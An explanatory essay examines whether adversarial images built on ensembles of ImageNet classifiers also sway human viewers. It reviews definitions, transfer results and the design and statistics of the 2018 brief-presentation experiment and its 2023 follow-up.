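# Do adversarial examples that transfer between neural networks also mislead human vision under brief presentation?

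## What adversarial examples are and what it means to fool a person

Adversarial examples are images, or other inputs, deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. The alteration is usually slight. A photograph of a school bus with faint noise added still looks like a school bus, yet a neural network may label it an ostrich. Images made to mislead one network often mislead others too, which researchers call transfer. For some years, transfer did not seem to extend to human vision. Then *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reported that such images also sway people who see them for about 65 milliseconds. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, found small shifts in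 people's choices with much weaker alterations and no time limit. What these findings imply about human vision depends a good deal on what one means by fooling a person.

### Classifiers, perturbations and ε

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability counts as the classifier's answer. The program receives the image as a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. In both studies the classifiers were neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever".

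Any change to the pixels, even a little more red in one spot, shifts those probabilities slightly. An adversarial perturbation is a set of such changes, computed so that their combined effect produces a wrong answer. Software computes it using the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value and how strongly the output will respond. It adjusts all the values slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

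An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one chosen wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker searches for the altered image x′ with the lowest value of −log P(target | x′), which is about 4.6 when the network gives the target class a probability of 1% and about 0.01 when it gives 99%. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrates the difference with an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gets in only if the system mistakes him for someone with access. Targeting also matters in experiments on people, because any smudge on a picture can cause errors, but there is no reason to expect those errors to favour the class the attacker chose.

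With no limit on the changes, the search could replace the cat with a dog. Most work therefore caps the largest change to any single pixel value, called the L∞ norm of the change, at a chosen limit ε: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 2, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2 is under 1% of the range, 8 is about 3%, and 16 is about 6%. Elsayed and colleagues used an ε of 32, about 12.5%, for most of their altered images.

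In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 survey participants each looked at 50 bird photographs, some clean and some with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and said whether each had been tampered with. They did poorly at the small sizes, caught most of the altered images from 4 upwards, and caught over 80% at 8. They had seen samples beforehand and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. Still, an ε of 32 is four times the largest size in the survey, and Elsayed and colleagues say they made their perturbations large enough to notice on the screen.

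*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a change of 1% per pixel can overturn an answer, using a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with n even when the limit on each change, ε, stays the same, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because some of its changes raise the sum and others lower it, so they mostly cancel.

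An L∞ cap limits how much each pixel can change, and is meant to keep the picture in its class. Goodfellow compares ways of measuring change on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In Euclidean distance, the closest two digits of different kinds are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves the image by 4.8 but leaves a 4 perfectly readable, so by this measure harmless noise is a bigger change than turning a 4 into a 9. By the L∞ measure, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3 against at least 0.76 for a change of digit (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). Capping every pixel stops an attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke.

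### Why people seemed immune

The name "adversarial examples" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). For every image and every network they tried, they found a perturbation that was hard to see but changed the network's answer. They had assumed that a good network should ignore such a small perturbation, because it cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. Their results on handwritten digits suggested a large gap between human and network vision. Heavy random noise made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread left the digits legible but reduced another classifier's accuracy to zero.

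A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published what became the standard illustration, a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a perturbation too faint to see is added. They described the differences in the 2013 images as "indistinguishable to the human eye". It seemed to follow that people could not be misled by a difference they could not see.

Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the accepted view was that transferable adversarial examples have no effect on human perception, but that no thorough experiment had tested it. The panda image is poor evidence for this view because its perturbation is smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) adds that many perturbations of this type would not change a single pixel on a monitor. Seeing a panda in that picture therefore doesn't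 show that a person can resist the perturbation. For larger perturbations, the evidence was that people who looked at the pictures at leisure still saw the same object, but leisurely viewing is a rather insensitive test for a weak influence.

### A definition that leaves room for people

The assumption that people are immune had also become part of the term's meaning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that the literature has no consistent definition. Goodfellow, who says he coined the phrase while helping to write the 2013 paper, favours a definition he and several co-authors proposed in 2017, that an adversarial example is an input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Elsayed and colleagues adopt this definition and stress that it is based on mistakes, regardless of what people would have answered, and does not require the perturbation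 to be invisible.

Both points are disputed. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe the attacker's aim as an input that the network gets wrong but that people classify correctly or cannot tell from the original. Because this definition makes human judgment the standard of correctness, any answer a person gave would be right by definition, and no image could count as an adversarial example for people, however badly it misled them.

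The other competing definition requires the perturbation to be invisible, as the 2013 usage did. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately returns to that usage, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) still treats small, imperceptible changes as the most widely accepted meaning. Elsayed and colleagues object that if a perturbation makes someone see a dog where they would have seen a cat, it has changed what they perceive, so it was not imperceptible.

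That argument works only if "imperceptible" means "without any effect on perception". The word can also mean, more weakly, that viewers cannot tell the picture has been altered, and a change of that kind could still influence a choice. The 2023 experiments at ε = 2 may be an example, given how badly people in the bird survey did at that size. Banning visible changes would therefore not make human adversarial examples impossible in every sense, but it would exclude the whole 2018 experiment, where the perturbations were plainly visible.

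Goodfellow also says that the attacker must intend an adversarial example to cause a mistake, but the example need not succeed. If success were required, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. *SoK* (2024), by contrast, counts only inputs that do cause a wrong answer. Goodfellow's definition allows researchers to show people images made to fool networks and measure how often the images cause mistakes.

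### When the right answer is in doubt

A definition based on mistakes needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on the person being tested. Some tasks have one, and Elsayed and colleagues give the example of judging whether a number is prime. Someone in a hurry may well say that 91 is prime, which is wrong because 91 is 7 times 13. A model that gives the same answer is also wrong, even though it agrees with the person.

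There is no such arithmetic for pictures. The same authors concede that a perturbed photograph is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so it is hard to say what its true class is. As a working rule, they assume that the altered image keeps the label people gave to the clean one. To make this rule reasonable, they chose ε so that a viewer without a time limit still gives the original class. By their criterion, a person who answers "snake" after a brief glimpse has been fooled if people with time to look say "spider".

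The 2018 paper offers little evidence that people still see the original class when they have enough time. It invites readers to look at the figures, and it reports asking 13 participants by email afterwards about one spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people an untimed version of the task with cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial images and 8.9% on control images that carried the same perturbations upside down. Most people therefore still classified most images correctly, but the adversarial images led to slightly more errors even without time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may have hidden some of the detail that distinguishes cats from dogs.

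The hardest case comes from Elsayed and colleagues. They took a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog and perturbed it towards "dog". The result resembles a dog even on a long look, and they see the resemblance already at ε = 8. Under the working rule the image is still a cat and anyone who says "dog" is mistaken, but by the criterion of the unhurried viewer it may have changed class. If it is still a cat because a real cat was photographed, then a print of the photograph painted over until it showed a spaniel would also be a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues kept the image out of the experiment and used it only to give an intuition of what the perturbations do.

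The problem extends beyond the cat image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a network trained to resist perturbations, using tiny photographs in ten classes and an ε of 8. The network misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images without seeing the original labels, and on that basis the team judged 727 of them "invalid", meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class. The exact count deserves little weight because there were only three human viewers, all from the team. It matters more that the paper describes such images in two ways, as images whose original label no longer applies and as attacks that transfer to people and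 expose the brittleness of human vision. Both descriptions fit the data, and the choice between them depends on whether the correct answer is the clean image's label or what a careful viewer sees in the altered image.

The 2018 criterion takes the correct label to be the one a careful viewer gives with unlimited time, so under it such a viewer cannot be fooled. Elsayed and colleagues say that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

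### Wrong answers, small shifts and guesses

Most of the experiments on people use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the offered answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and cannot decline. Some offer more options. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of how people and networks cope with distorted images, gave 19 participants 16 classes to choose from. With two options, random guesses would split evenly, so enough trials can reveal even a slight preference. But participants who see something else have no way to report it. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this problem with the first experiment. If people press "cat" more often for an altered dog, they may be seeing a cat, or only a dog that looks less like a dog.

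The 2018 experiment combined forced choice with a mask, a high-contrast pattern that appears right after the image and cuts short its visual processing. The image stayed on the screen for 63 milliseconds in most sessions, followed by ten random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Under these conditions, people make errors even on clean photographs. The task was made this difficult on purpose, because a weak effect could not show up if viewers got everything right.

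Reports of these studies tend to use the word "fooled" for quite different findings. The simplest is a wrong answer. For example, the picture shows a dog, "dog" is one of the options, and the person presses "cat". Because people make mistakes when hurried anyway, this is evidence of an adversarial effect only if it happens more often than with clean or control images.

A slight shift in people's choices is a weaker effect than a mistake. In one of the 2023 experiments, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, and said which looked more like a cat. Neither version looked like a cat, so there was no wrong answer. At ε = 2, people picked the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, where chance would give 50%. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials. A reliable 52% is evidence that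 the perturbation has some influence on people. It is not a mistake under the definition that Elsayed and colleagues chose, so it does not show that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat.

People can guess how a machine would label an image while still seeing exactly what is on the screen. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that human intuition predicts fairly well how networks will label adversarial images, including some that show no recognisable object. Its authors doubt that anybody could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even under forced choice. Participants can also guess in tasks that do not ask them to. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that when the alteration is conspicuous, a participant can work out how another person would probably answer, and give that answer.

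## How images are built to fool networks they were not made on

A gradient search needs full access to the network under attack, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Researchers who want to mislead human vision therefore have to compute the perturbation on artificial networks and hope it transfers to people.

### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in 2013. They trained several small classifiers on handwritten digits, altered the digits just enough to reduce one classifier's accuracy to zero, and gave the altered digits to the others. Two of the classifiers were networks of the same type but different size, and both had labelled every training digit correctly. Digits altered to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. These rates are modest,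 but random noise more than one and a half times as large fooled neither network. The team also trained networks on separate halves of the training digits. A fairly large share of the perturbations still transferred, so they did not depend only on quirks of one network or one set of training images.

Later work found that adversarial examples can transfer between quite different kinds of program, such as from a neural network to a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports success rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and the data.

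Much of that variation comes from different definitions of success. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network made another network misclassify 61% to 95% of the photographs. Targeted perturbations made the second network give the chosen class in only 0% to 4% of cases, and larger perturbations didn't help. An experiment that aims to make people answer "dog" needs targeted transfer.

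To improve transfer, the 2016 team attacked an ensemble of several networks at once. An image that fools every network in a group is more likely to fool one outside it. They computed targeted perturbations on four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth. The success rate rose to 11% when the fifth was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and between 38% and 46% when it was one of three versions of ResNet. These perturbations were about a third larger than the single-network ones, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since larger perturbations had not helped before. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because the ensemble used against each one included the other two.

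The team also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose networks, training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged that 18% of the targeted images made on an ensemble got labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. For example, the labels for a picture of a pug altered towards "sea lion" included "sea seal" and "ocean".

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the ensemble from 1 to 64 networks at ε = 8. Each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points to targeted success on other networks. Averaging the gradients worked badly in large ensembles because the directions that suited different networks tended to cancel, so the group needed search methods that reduce this conflict. The attack method also matters. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026),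 success falls as the ensemble shrinks, but a newer attack computed on one network beats an older one computed on three.

### From 1,000 classes to six

Elsayed and colleagues used the ensemble approach to make images for human participants. Ordinary participants could not name many of ImageNet's classes, so the team grouped some of them into six everyday classes: dog, cat, spider, snake, broccoli and cabbage. They paired these classes, so an image of a dog was always altered towards "cat".

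To get the probability of an everyday class, they add up the probabilities of its members. If Pₖ(i | x) is the probability that network k gives to ImageNet class i for image x, then

Pₖ(dog | x) = Σ Pₖ(i | x), summed over all the dog breeds i.

A network that gives 30% to one breed, 25% to another and 10% to the rest of the breeds together thus gives 65% to "dog". The attack then works with the log-odds of this probability:

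Fₖ = log [Pₖ / (1 − Pₖ)].

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. The term 1 − Pₖ covers every ImageNet class outside the target, not just the other member of the pair, so a perturbation towards "dog" has to make "dog" more likely than teapots and lorries as well as cats. Participants choose only between dog and cat.

### Combining ten networks

The ensemble had ten networks from two families, Inception and ResNet, all trained on ImageNet. Elsayed and colleagues average the ten log-odds and turn the result back into a probability:

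F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F₁₀) / 10

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)).

The attack then searches for the image that minimizes J = −log P, the same quantity as in an attack on a single network.

Suppose the ensemble had only two networks, and they gave the target class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20. Their log-odds are log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60 and log(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.39, which average to about 1.60, or a probability of about 0.83. By that measure the ensemble is fooled, even though the second network gives the target class a probability of only 0.20.

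The gap widens if the first network's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. Its log-odds double to about 9.21, and the ensemble's probability climbs to 0.98 while the second network's stays at 0.20. One strongly fooled network can therefore push the ensemble toward the target class even when another is not fooled. The 2016 attack averaged plain probabilities, which limits this effect because networks at 1.00 and 0.20 average only 0.60. Even so, individual members of those ensembles gave the target class on 63% to 99% of the images, and Liu and colleagues noted that the search does not force every member to be fooled.

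Elsayed and colleagues kept an altered image only if it fooled all ten networks. But for one condition, in which neither answer offered to the participant was correct, they accepted images that fooled at least seven.

### The search, one step at a time

Before the attack, the team compressed each photograph's pixel values from 0–255 to 40–215, so that a change of up to 40 could not push a value outside the original range. This lowers the contrast and makes the perturbation larger relative to the picture. An ε of 32 is about 18% of the compressed range.

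The search starts from this clean image x and repeats one update:

xₙ = clip(xₙ₋₁ − 2 · sign(∇J), x − ε, x + ε).

Here ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the pixel values, computed at the current image xₙ₋₁. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly 2, however much it affects J. The clip function then keeps each value within ε of its original. With ε = 32, a value needs at least 16 steps in the same direction to reach the limit.

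If the largest change in a finished perturbation was below ε, the team scaled up the whole perturbation until that change reached ε. They raised ε to 40 for the condition without a correct answer. Each photograph got its own perturbation.

### A blur that imitates the eye

A network of this kind receives the whole picture at the same resolution. The human eye resolves fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, and its resolution falls off steadily beyond that. Participants sat 61 centimetres from pictures about 15 centimetres wide, so when they looked at the middle of a picture, its corners were about 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. A perturbation that relied on fine detail in a corner could change a network's answer without the viewer's eye registering it.

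Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a "retinal layer" in front of the networks, which blurs the image more and more towards its edges. For each point, the layer first computes the angle from the centre of gaze,

θ = arctan(distance from the image's centre / viewing distance).

The layer then calculates the finest separation the eye can resolve at that angle, r = min(aθ, b), where the constants a and b come from measurements of macaque vision. r grows in proportion to the angle, up to a maximum of b. The layer converts r into pixels, blurs several copies of the image by different amounts, and mixes them so that each point loses the detail finer than r.

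The software can also compute the gradient through the blur. Fine detail that the blur removes has no effect on the networks' output, so adding it does not help fool them. Near the edges of the image, neighbouring pixels will tend to change in the same direction and form patches coarse enough for the eye to see.

The main text of the 2018 paper describes a blurring layer in front of every network, but the appendix lists five of the ten networks as trained with it. The other five were trained on sharp photographs. The ensemble includes four network designs in both forms, and the versions trained with the blur were about 3.5 to 5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

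### How well the images fooled other networks

In the main condition, the team kept only images on which all ten networks failed, so the attack's perfect success rate against those networks was guaranteed. The informative test used two further networks not used in the search or the selection: an Inception network whose training had included adversarial examples, and a ResNet. Both classified more than 75% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. The table gives the share of altered images on which the attack succeeded.

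| Held-out network | Cats and dogs | Spiders and snakes | Broccoli and cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | 87% | 85% | 57% |
| Inception V3, trained partly on adversarial examples | 89% | 87% | 74% |

As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics but no longer lines up with the picture. It succeeded on at most 1.5% of images. The effect on the networks therefore depends on how the perturbation lines up with the photograph, not on general damage to the picture.

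The rates are far higher than the 11% to 46% reported in 2016, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the newer attack had an easier target. It needed only a broad class, so any of 120 breeds counted as "dog", while the 2016 attack needed one exact label. The limits on perturbation size also differed.

The held-out networks were also close relatives of the ones under attack, which included a ResNet V2 50 trained with the retinal layer and two versions of Inception V3. So the test shows transfer to separately trained networks of similar design, but gives little idea of how the images would do on a very different visual system. In 2016, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which had no such relatives in the ensemble, were much harder to fool than the ResNets, and human vision surely differs from the attacked networks more than either of them does.

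### Perturbations that start to look like something

Some stronger attacks produce images that look a little like the object the network wrongly reports, which gave Elsayed and colleagues another reason to expect some effect on people. In 2017, Athalye altered a photograph of a cat so that a network labelled it a computer even after rotation and other geometric changes, and parts of the altered cat look rather like a computer. Brown and colleagues made a patch that causes a network to output "toaster" from many viewpoints, and the patch looks somewhat like a toaster. By contrast, the perturbation that makes a network label a panda "gibbon" shows no recognisable structure even when magnified, and it has only a limited ability to fool other networks.

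This might happen because a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one network at one exact position will probably fail when the network or the position changes, while a pattern that resembles a toaster is more likely to keep working. If strong attacks do add signs of the target class, people might respond to them too, though whether perturbations carry features that people use is a separate question.

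Still, these examples are hand-picked, and Elsayed and colleagues claim only that such attacks "sometimes" look meaningful. Both were also built to survive changes of viewpoint, which is different from transferring between networks. The 2024 study of ensemble size is more relevant to transfer. In its pictures, the perturbations look more like the target class as the number of networks grows, but this evidence also comes from looking at pictures, which no panel of viewers rated.

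Liu and colleagues observe that when ε is 16 or more in their attacks, the original photograph has almost no influence on the networks, and the attack effectively generates an image of the target. The 2018 perturbations were at least twice that size. A perturbation that looks like a dog may therefore be a partial image of a dog, which would make it less surprising that people notice it.

Agreement among networks does not guarantee an effect on people either. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) selected adversarial images to which several networks confidently gave the same label, and found that people seldom chose that label.

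### Which ingredients matter for people

The 2018 experiment on people combined a large ε, ten networks and the retinal layer. To gauge what each contributed, Elsayed and colleagues made variants of their doglike cat image. They varied ε from 8 to 40, left out the retinal layer, and reduced the ensemble step by step from ten networks to one. They judged by eye that the cat looked less like a dog without the retinal layer and much less like one with fewer networks. They suspected that the retinal layer and the large ensemble were both important and that ε could be smaller.

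The researchers judged the images themselves instead of running an experiment on people. They knew the target, had unlimited time, and had chosen a cat that already resembled a dog. They called the comparison preliminary and left the questions for future work.

Veerabadran and colleagues later had data on two of these guesses. They confirmed the one about ε, since perturbations as small as ε = 2 had a measurable effect on people and the effect grew as ε rose to 16. Their data did not support the guess about the retinal layer. They kept the layer but described it as "not essential", because they could not detect a reliably strong increase in its influence on people's choices.

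That finding may not apply to the 2018 experiment. The layer's blur is computed for a viewer at a known distance looking at the centre of the picture. The 2018 experiment nearly met those conditions, with a fixed chair, a cross to look at and a very short presentation. The later experiments, apart from a reanalysis of the first one, ran online, on screens of unknown size and with unlimited time to look around the image. If the team tested the layer under these online conditions, as the context suggests, the layer had little chance to help.

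The evidence on how the number of networks matters is indirect. Most of the 2023 experiments used six networks instead of ten. One experiment used perturbations computed on just two networks at a time, and these still shifted people's choices slightly in the intended direction, so an ensemble of ten is not necessary for some effect on people. But the experiments also differ in their images, networks and viewing conditions, so we can't tell from them how much each additional network adds.

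## The 2018 experiment with brief presentation

After the altered photographs did well against networks outside the ensemble, the researchers showed them to people. If a perturbation affects people as it affects networks, someone who glimpses a photograph of a dog altered towards "cat" should press "cat" more often than usual. Deciding what counts as usual is hard, and most of the design deals with that problem. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the paper, describes the procedure. Veerabadran and colleagues add some details in a later reanalysis of the same data.

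### One trial

The 38 participants worked at the researchers' institute but not on the team's projects. Each sat in a dim room and, on each trial, looked at a cross for half a second to a second. Then a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by the mask for 200 milliseconds. The participant had 2.2 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the session, to press one of two buttons. Answering quickly did not make the next trial start sooner, so participants had no reason to rush.

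Each session used only one of the three pairs of classes, and the button for each class varied at random between sessions. Each participant completed between 140 and 950 trials. Not all participants did every pair; 35 did cats and dogs, 24 did spiders and snakes, and 32 did broccoli and cabbage.

The team also removed photographs that people could sort by colour or brightness alone. For example, pictures with large green lawns almost always showed dogs, so a participant could have scored well by pressing "dog" whenever they saw green.

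### Four kinds of image

Clean photographs were the baseline for the perturbed ones, which had an ε of 32. More mistakes on the perturbed photographs would not mean much by themselves, because almost any pattern laid over a briefly shown picture makes it harder to recognise.

The flipped control addresses that problem by turning the perturbation upside down, so a dark streak that ran along the dog's ear now lies across the carpet. If the perturbation works only by making pictures noisier, the flipped version should cause just as many mistakes.

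The flipped control's success rate on the held-out networks, 1.5% at most, counts only answers that name the target class, but the flipped pattern also caused other mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues report that the ResNet's accuracy fell from between 96% and 99% on clean photographs to between 85% and 93% on flipped ones, and the Inception network's from 99% or more to between 92% and 95%. So the control causes some errors, as a good control should, but it hardly steers the networks toward the target class. A network that no longer recognises a cabbage can give any of its other labels, whereas a participant who can't recognise it has to say "broccoli" or "cabbage", and will say "broccoli" about half the time.

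In the fourth condition, which the paper calls "false", neither answer was correct. During a session on cats and dogs, the screen might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog". The team used a slightly larger ε of 40 here, and altered half of the images towards each class. A participant who says "dog" whenever an image is unclear will therefore match the target class on about half of the trials, as will one who sees only a blur and guesses. The match rate can rise above 50% only if the answers depend on which class the perturbation targeted.

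### What people chose

In the false condition, people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, by a statistically significant margin. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The vegetables had also been the hardest pair on the held-out networks.

When the correct answer was available, participants were less accurate on perturbed photographs than on either clean photographs or the flipped control. The table gives the number of participants who did worse on the perturbed photographs. The last column gives the p-values Elsayed and colleagues report for the comparison with the flipped control. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the perturbation's alignment had no effect.

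| Class pair | Participants | Worse than on clean | Worse than on flipped | p-value against flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | below 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | below 0.001 |

The total is 69 out of 91 in the comparison with clean photographs, but that comparison doesn't separate an adversarial effect from the effect of ordinary noise. The total is 61 out of 91 in the comparison with the flipped control.

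The results for the individual pairs look less secure judging by these counts alone. If each participant were equally likely to do worse on the perturbed or the flipped images, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 13, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. The figure is about 15% for 16 to 8 and 2% for 23 to 9, so only the vegetables would pass the usual 5% threshold.

The paper's own p-values are much smaller for two of the pairs, partly because a coin-toss test discards information about how much worse each person did. But Elsayed and colleagues also describe these results as averages "across all trials". If their test counted every trial as a separate observation, it treated hundreds of answers from one person as though they came from hundreds of people, which would make the p-values too small.

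Veerabadran and colleagues avoid the second problem in their reanalysis by computing one error rate for each person and class pair, then pooling the three pairs. The error rate was higher on perturbed than on flipped images, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (t(91) = 4.463, p < 0.001).

This effect is clear but small. On the same perturbed photographs, the held-out networks' accuracy fell to between 6% and 17%. The individual images that illustrate the paper make the effect on people look larger. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the slides for a talk that September, includes a photograph of a dog that all 7 viewers of the perturbed version called a cat. Two of 7 viewers said "cat" to the clean version, and 1 of 6 to the flipped version. The team picked this photograph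 because people so often got it wrong. The average difference was 4 to 9 points, so most of the other perturbed photographs must have had far less influence.

### Ninety-one measurements from 38 people

The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary from one sample to the next. The usual formula assumes that the 91 measurements (35, 24 and 32 from the three class pairs) are independent, but they can't be entirely independent because 38 people produced them. If some people are more easily swayed than others, whatever the picture shows, a person's second and third measurements partly repeat the first.

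In the worst case, each person's measurements would be exact copies of each other. The data would then contain 38 independent measurements instead of 91, and the standard error would grow by a factor of √(91/38), about 1.55. That would reduce t from 4.46 to about 2.9, or slightly less if the number of pairs varied much from person to person. Veerabadran and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. With 38 people, that test needs a t of about 1.7 to pass the 5% threshold, so the repeated use of the same people weakens the result but does not overturn it.

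Another oddity in the published figures probably has the opposite effect. The paper gives the effect size as a Cohen's d of 0.66, which is the average difference divided by the spread of the data. For 91 people who each saw both kinds of image, a t of 4.463 would normally go with a d of 4.463/√91, or about 0.47. The formula for two separate groups of 91 people, 4.463 × √(2/91), gives 0.66. Perhaps the team compared the error rates as if different people had produced them. That would discard the main advantage of testing everyone in both conditions, which is that a person's general skill at the task cancels out. A paired test would then probably have given a larger t.

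A test across people supports the claim that other people would respond similarly to these photographs, but it doesn't show whether other photographs would work as well. The team started only with photographs that all ten networks in the ensemble classified correctly, and kept a perturbed version only if all ten misclassified it. The effect of 4 to 9 points was therefore measured only on successful attacks, and it might well be smaller on an unfiltered set.

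### Response times

Elsayed and colleagues also measured response times. In the false condition, people responded fastest to spiders and snakes, then to cats and dogs, and slowest to broccoli and cabbage. The bias followed the same order and was strongest for spiders and snakes. The researchers report a correlation of −1 between response time and bias (p < 0.01) and suggest that people were more confident where the perturbation worked better.

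A correlation of −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation, but this one is based on only three data points. If speed and bias were unrelated, three pairs would still fall in this order one time in six. The p-value is small because the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, but the confidence hypothesis doesn't require a linear relationship. The p-value also depends on treating the three pairs as random draws from a larger population of class pairs, when the team chose them because they were familiar. The pairs differ in other ways too. People may decide faster between "spider" and "snake" than between two green vegetables, whatever image they are shown.

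A comparison within each pair avoids that last problem. The team divided each pair's false trials into the fastest, middle and slowest thirds. The bias was significant among the quick answers but not the slow ones. According to the slides by Elsayed and colleagues, four of the nine groups of trials showed no significant bias, with p-values from 0.05 to 0.31.

This is better evidence, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the two groups differ. That requires a test of the difference itself. Even if the bias is weaker in slow answers, confidence is one of several possible explanations. Slow trials could include more cases where the participant had looked away or seen nothing useful and eventually guessed, and guesses pull the rate towards 50% for any kind of image.

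When the correct answer was available, the pattern reversed. People took longer over perturbed photographs than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were significant. Elsayed and colleagues note that this seems to contradict the result from the false condition. They suggest that a dog altered towards "cat" contains evidence for both answers, and that the competition makes people less confident. They may be right, but people would also slow down if the perturbation simply made important parts of the picture hard to make out. Their account can explain both faster answers in one condition and slower answers in the other, so the response times are only weak evidence for it.

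### Did the perturbation hide the dog?

The most serious objection to the main comparison comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, many of whom worked on the original experiment. They point out that a perturbation could hide important parts of the picture, which they call obfuscation. The flipped control keeps the perturbation's pixel values but moves them, and their position may matter a good deal to a human viewer. A perturbation could cover the parts of a photograph that distinguish a dog from a cat, while its flipped version covers a patch of wall. People would then make more mistakes on the perturbed photograph even if nothing in it looked like a cat.

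There is some reason to think the perturbations' effects depend on where they fall in the image. When Elsayed and colleagues looked through their images, they noticed that some perturbations broke up the edges of objects, while others strengthened edges or created new ones. Others altered textures or made use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel value is easier to see. They warn against relying too much on their own visual inspection, since they designed the images to mislead human vision. Still, a pattern that breaks up the outline of an ear has to lie on that outline. If the pattern is turned upside down, it will usually miss the ear and leave the outline intact. Similarly, a pattern placed in a dark area becomes less visible if turning it over moves it to a bright one. An upside-down perturbation can therefore have the same pixel statistics as the original but interfere less with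 what the viewer sees.

In the later untimed test with cats and dogs, the gap between perturbed and flipped images was 4.6 points, within the range of 4 to 9 points from the brief-presentation experiment, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. But the experiments used different people and conditions, and the brief-presentation figure covers all three class pairs, so subtracting one figure from the other isn't valid. The untimed difference might also come from details that still look catlike when people have time to examine them.

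The false condition is the best evidence that the perturbations do more than conceal parts of the object. Covering parts of an aeroplane may make it harder to recognise, but the image contains neither a dog nor a cat, so concealment alone doesn't explain why people lean towards "dog" when the perturbation targets "dog" and towards "cat" when it targets "cat". The 2023 paper says the brief experiment has not established whether the effect is specific to the target class. This is fair for the comparison the paper reanalyses, which leaves out the false condition, but too pessimistic about the 2018 experiment as a whole.

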